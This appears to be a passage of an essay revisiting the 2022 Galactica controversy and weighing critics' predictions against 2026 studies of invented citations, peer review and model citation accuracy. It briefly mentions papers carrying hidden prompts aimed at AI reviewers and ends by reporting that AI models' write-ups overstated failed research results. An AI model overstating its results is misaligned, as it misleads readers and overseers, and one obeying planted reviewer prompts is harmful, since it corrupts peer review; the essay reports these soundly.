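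Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, was more concerned with the release in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* (Ng, 2022). He supported the Galactica team and found their work impressive, but he would have preferred Meta to assess the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. Taylor's later admission that the team had released a base model "without checks" is consistent with this concern. Ng also thought that distrust of Meta had made the reaction harsher, and that a lesser-known company would have had more leeway. He didn't think a careful release would solve everything, because a model that makes up facts can still do well at predicting text. Making language models more factual, he thought, would probably take a different training objective or design.

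The Decoder doubted that stopping Galactica would achieve much. It argued that researchers could turn to general language models for help with their papers, and that those might be even less accurate about science.

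## Has what the critics predicted come true?

On 18 November 2022, with the demo already offline, LeCun kept asking the critics on Twitter, "Where's the harm?" Bender and Hanna went through his posts on their podcast and complained that he wouldn't accept any of the answers. LeCun asked how getting past Galactica's filters to produce toxic text was easier than just writing it. On 21 November he argued that if people could so easily use language models to flood the world with disinformation, "it would have happened already". Bots did spread misinformation, he wrote, but so far they had been "little more than an annoyance".

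Bender replied that the harm came from doing this at scale and in a scientific style. But LeCun had a point about the record so far. The Decoder noted the same week that the flood of fake news people had feared from GPT-3 did not seem to have arrived, even though similar models were by then freely available.

The weakness in his argument is that few people were using language models in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days after his post. After the Galactica affair, Marcus wrote in Communications of the ACM that Russian troll farms had spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while language models cost almost nothing to run.

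LeCun was talking about disinformation in general, including on social media, but Galactica's critics were mostly worried about science. The evidence there is now much better because researchers can count invented references.

### How many invented references are there?

The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

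Their software looked up each title in two large databases and then tried Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. The team therefore measured how often searches failed before language models were in wide use, and counted only the increase since then as invented references. The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Share of references that are invented | Estimated number that month |
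|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mathematics, physics, computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimated 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025, assuming that these trends continued to the end of the year. The estimate also assumes that ordinary errors stayed about as common as before. The method misses any invented reference that uses a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, describes one that gave a real paper's title and venue but got every author wrong.

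Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a separate audit of biomedical papers, which The Lancet published in 2026. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which had a researcher on the team, the audit found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 articles from January 2023 to February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

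For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many invented references in a single month as Topaz's team found in three years. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no such number, so the team could catch it only if a person or software had attached a wrong one. The team also didn't measure how many fakes its system missed. Zhao's method could overcount, because anything that made real titles harder to find after 2022 would be counted as invention. The true number for biomedicine is probably between the two estimates, but both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

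Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, studied a smaller sample and relied more on manual checking. Software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on machine learning and computer security. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for them by hand. They could not trace 603, and another 136 were garbled references to real papers.

Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of the conference papers had at least one bad reference of either kind, and in 2025 the figure was 1.61%. So bad references were already fairly common before ChatGPT. One paper at a 2022 security conference cited an article called "Heimdallr" from the proceedings of another conference, which don't contain it. Other fakes look much more like a chatbot's work, such as a 2023 article by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" cited in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading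 machine-learning conference.

Counts in particular fields also show a recent increase:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were at the most recent one.
- Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the share of articles with such references by scientists in the Netherlands has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived.
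- In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 inventions among 464 suspicious references. But at the field's main conference the number went from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Black was therefore right that invented references would get into published papers, but they are still a small share of all references. Even the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical journals is only about one in 370.

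### AI wording and false content

None of these counts proves that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. Topaz told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that the Lancet audit showed that the problem exists but not what caused it. He also blamed paper mills, which sell manuscripts, and journals that don't check references.

AI is still the most likely main cause. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much authors had used AI. Fields with more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs.

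A paragraph polished by a chatbot can still be accurate, though, and many scientists use chatbots this way. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 75 of the 86 researchers who answered the question said they used AI tools for research. Of those 75, 29% used them to polish almost every sentence and 47% used them only for difficult paragraphs.

LeCun had predicted that papers written with Galactica's help would still contain "new and interesting science", and the pattern of errors partly supports him. The share of PubMed Central papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.018 points. If fraudsters were behind most of the increase, many papers would have largely fake reference lists. Most of the affected papers look like ordinary work by people who used a chatbot and didn't check everything.

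Some researchers did check their references, which LeCun, in his reply to Greene, had called the job of academics. Topaz told 林 that he had used a chatbot to polish one of his own commentaries. He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so he went through all of them, but a journal editor still found one that didn't exist.

Black also expected the fakes to carry real researchers' names, and many do. When Zhao and colleagues could match the supposed author to a real person, that person tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than researchers credited in comparable real references. Other names are invented. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preprint that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to people who apparently don't exist.

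### Was any of this Galactica's doing?

Galactica itself probably caused very little of what the critics predicted. It came out two weeks before ChatGPT, so timing alone can't separate their effects. But the Galactica demo was online for two days, while ChatGPT stayed online and other companies released competitors. Someone may have written a manuscript with Galactica's downloadable files, but none of these studies identifies such a case.

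The steepest rise also came late, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz noted that biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, which explains only part of the delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools that search the web and add citations automatically may be a bigger factor.

Marcus was wrong to see Galactica as the tipping point for misinformation, but his worry about text that takes little effort to produce applies much better to the chatbots that followed.

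### Reviewers and copied references

Black also predicted that the fakes would be hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. So the moderators were stopping a disproportionate number of bad papers, although checking references isn't their main job. But an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through.

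Peer review did no better at catching invented references. The team compared 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. The most influential journals had lower rates, but across the broad middle, a journal's influence made little consistent difference.

The survey by Xu and colleagues helps explain this. Of 30 respondents who had reviewed papers, 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. That is a small group of volunteers, but a paper may have 50 references, and few reviewers have time to look up each one. Editors make mistakes with references too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial by a higher-education journal's editors in which at least nine of the 31 references were wrong or didn't exist.

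In 2022 Black joked that if science was going to have fake papers, it might as well have fake reviews of them. Retraction Watch's headline is about published papers that contain prompts addressed to AI reviewers, which is close to what Black described.

There is weaker evidence for Black's prediction that real papers would cite the fakes and so pass them on. The University of Eastern Finland says that other articles have already cited some of the references in the Lancet audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatments. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real machine-learning paper, AugMix, in 16 different papers. That error probably came from the "cite" button on a conference website, so it shows that authors copy references without checking them, but not that they copy references invented by AI.

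Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Two chatbots could invent the same title independently, so not all of these are copies. Their main count of fakes accepted a missing title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. A fake cited by enough papers would not be counted, and it could also fool a careful author who looked it up.

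### What publishers have done

Some journals have retracted papers. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe three cases:

- In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the aging brain. The authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references don't appear in public databases.
- In May 2026 the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper by an American high-school student who had used AI to find and understand sources. The journal also found evidence of manipulated peer review.
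- In December 2025 a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on birth rates in Hong Kong. The senior author gave up a post as associate dean.

The PNAS case is especially telling because the task was simple. A language model was asked to convert identifiers into references, which ordinary software does reliably, and it wrote plausible references instead of converting the identifiers.

To prevent invented references, the Science family of journals checks references automatically. It told reporters that it had not found an invented one in a published paper. arXiv has threatened a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, according to The Decoder. But when Topaz's team did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

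The problem of made-up references looks fixable. The Lancet team wants publishers to check the references in every manuscript, and 66 of the 94 researchers in Xu's survey strongly supported automatic checks. Checking whether a paper exists is much easier than checking whether it supports the sentence that cites it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two big audits, both of which looked only for references that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think real papers are more often cited for claims they don't contain than made-up papers are cited at all. Black worried mainly about false text, which nobody has counted on a similar scale.

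### Do newer models still invent references?

Language models still invent references, although the rate depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most of them from 2025, for lists of papers in 40 areas of computing. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for one from Tencent, with GPT-5 at 51%. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but the team reached the models through another company's service, which may not have given the models their full search tools. The team also asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, which encourages a model to fill up the list.

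Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave models an easier task. They supplied GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, with the title and first author or authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were completely correct. Most of the faulty references were to real papers but had wrong details, which is less serious than inventing a paper. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Galactica also did best on papers that many others had cited.

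Links have a similar problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents gave as sources. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate averaged 10.7% for the two research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for the simpler systems.

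Marcus complained that Galactica couldn't look things up. These results suggest he was right to want retrieval but that search alone isn't enough, because a model can find the right page and still write the reference from memory. Ordinary software helps a lot. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against official records, the share of completely correct ones rose to 78.3%. In the study of links, a small checking tool cut the share of dead links to under 1%.

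Companies have since replaced many of these models, and the newer ones may well do better. But the rate of invented references in biomedical papers was still rising in early 2026.

### Could a language model do science at all?

Bender's objection applied to any language model and went beyond Galactica's unreliability. Xu and colleagues still use Bender's idea of the "stochastic parrot" to explain why models invent references. Bender and Hanna have since written the book *The AI Con*, so they don't seem to have softened their views.

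Her objection now looks wrong as a claim about what language models can ever do. In 2026, AI systems produced new results in mathematics, including proofs that computers have checked.

These proofs are new research with mathematical content, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a language model can only imitate the look of mathematics.

A defender of Bender could point out that these systems are very different from Galactica. Their developers have trained them to solve problems as well as to predict text, and they can work for days, testing ideas and throwing out the bad ones. Her narrower point, that fluent text is no evidence that anyone has done the work, still holds. Mathematicians don't have to trust the model's prose because a proof checker goes through every step, but most of science has nothing comparable.

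In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that when research done by AI models failed, the models' write-ups overstated the results, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-ups.
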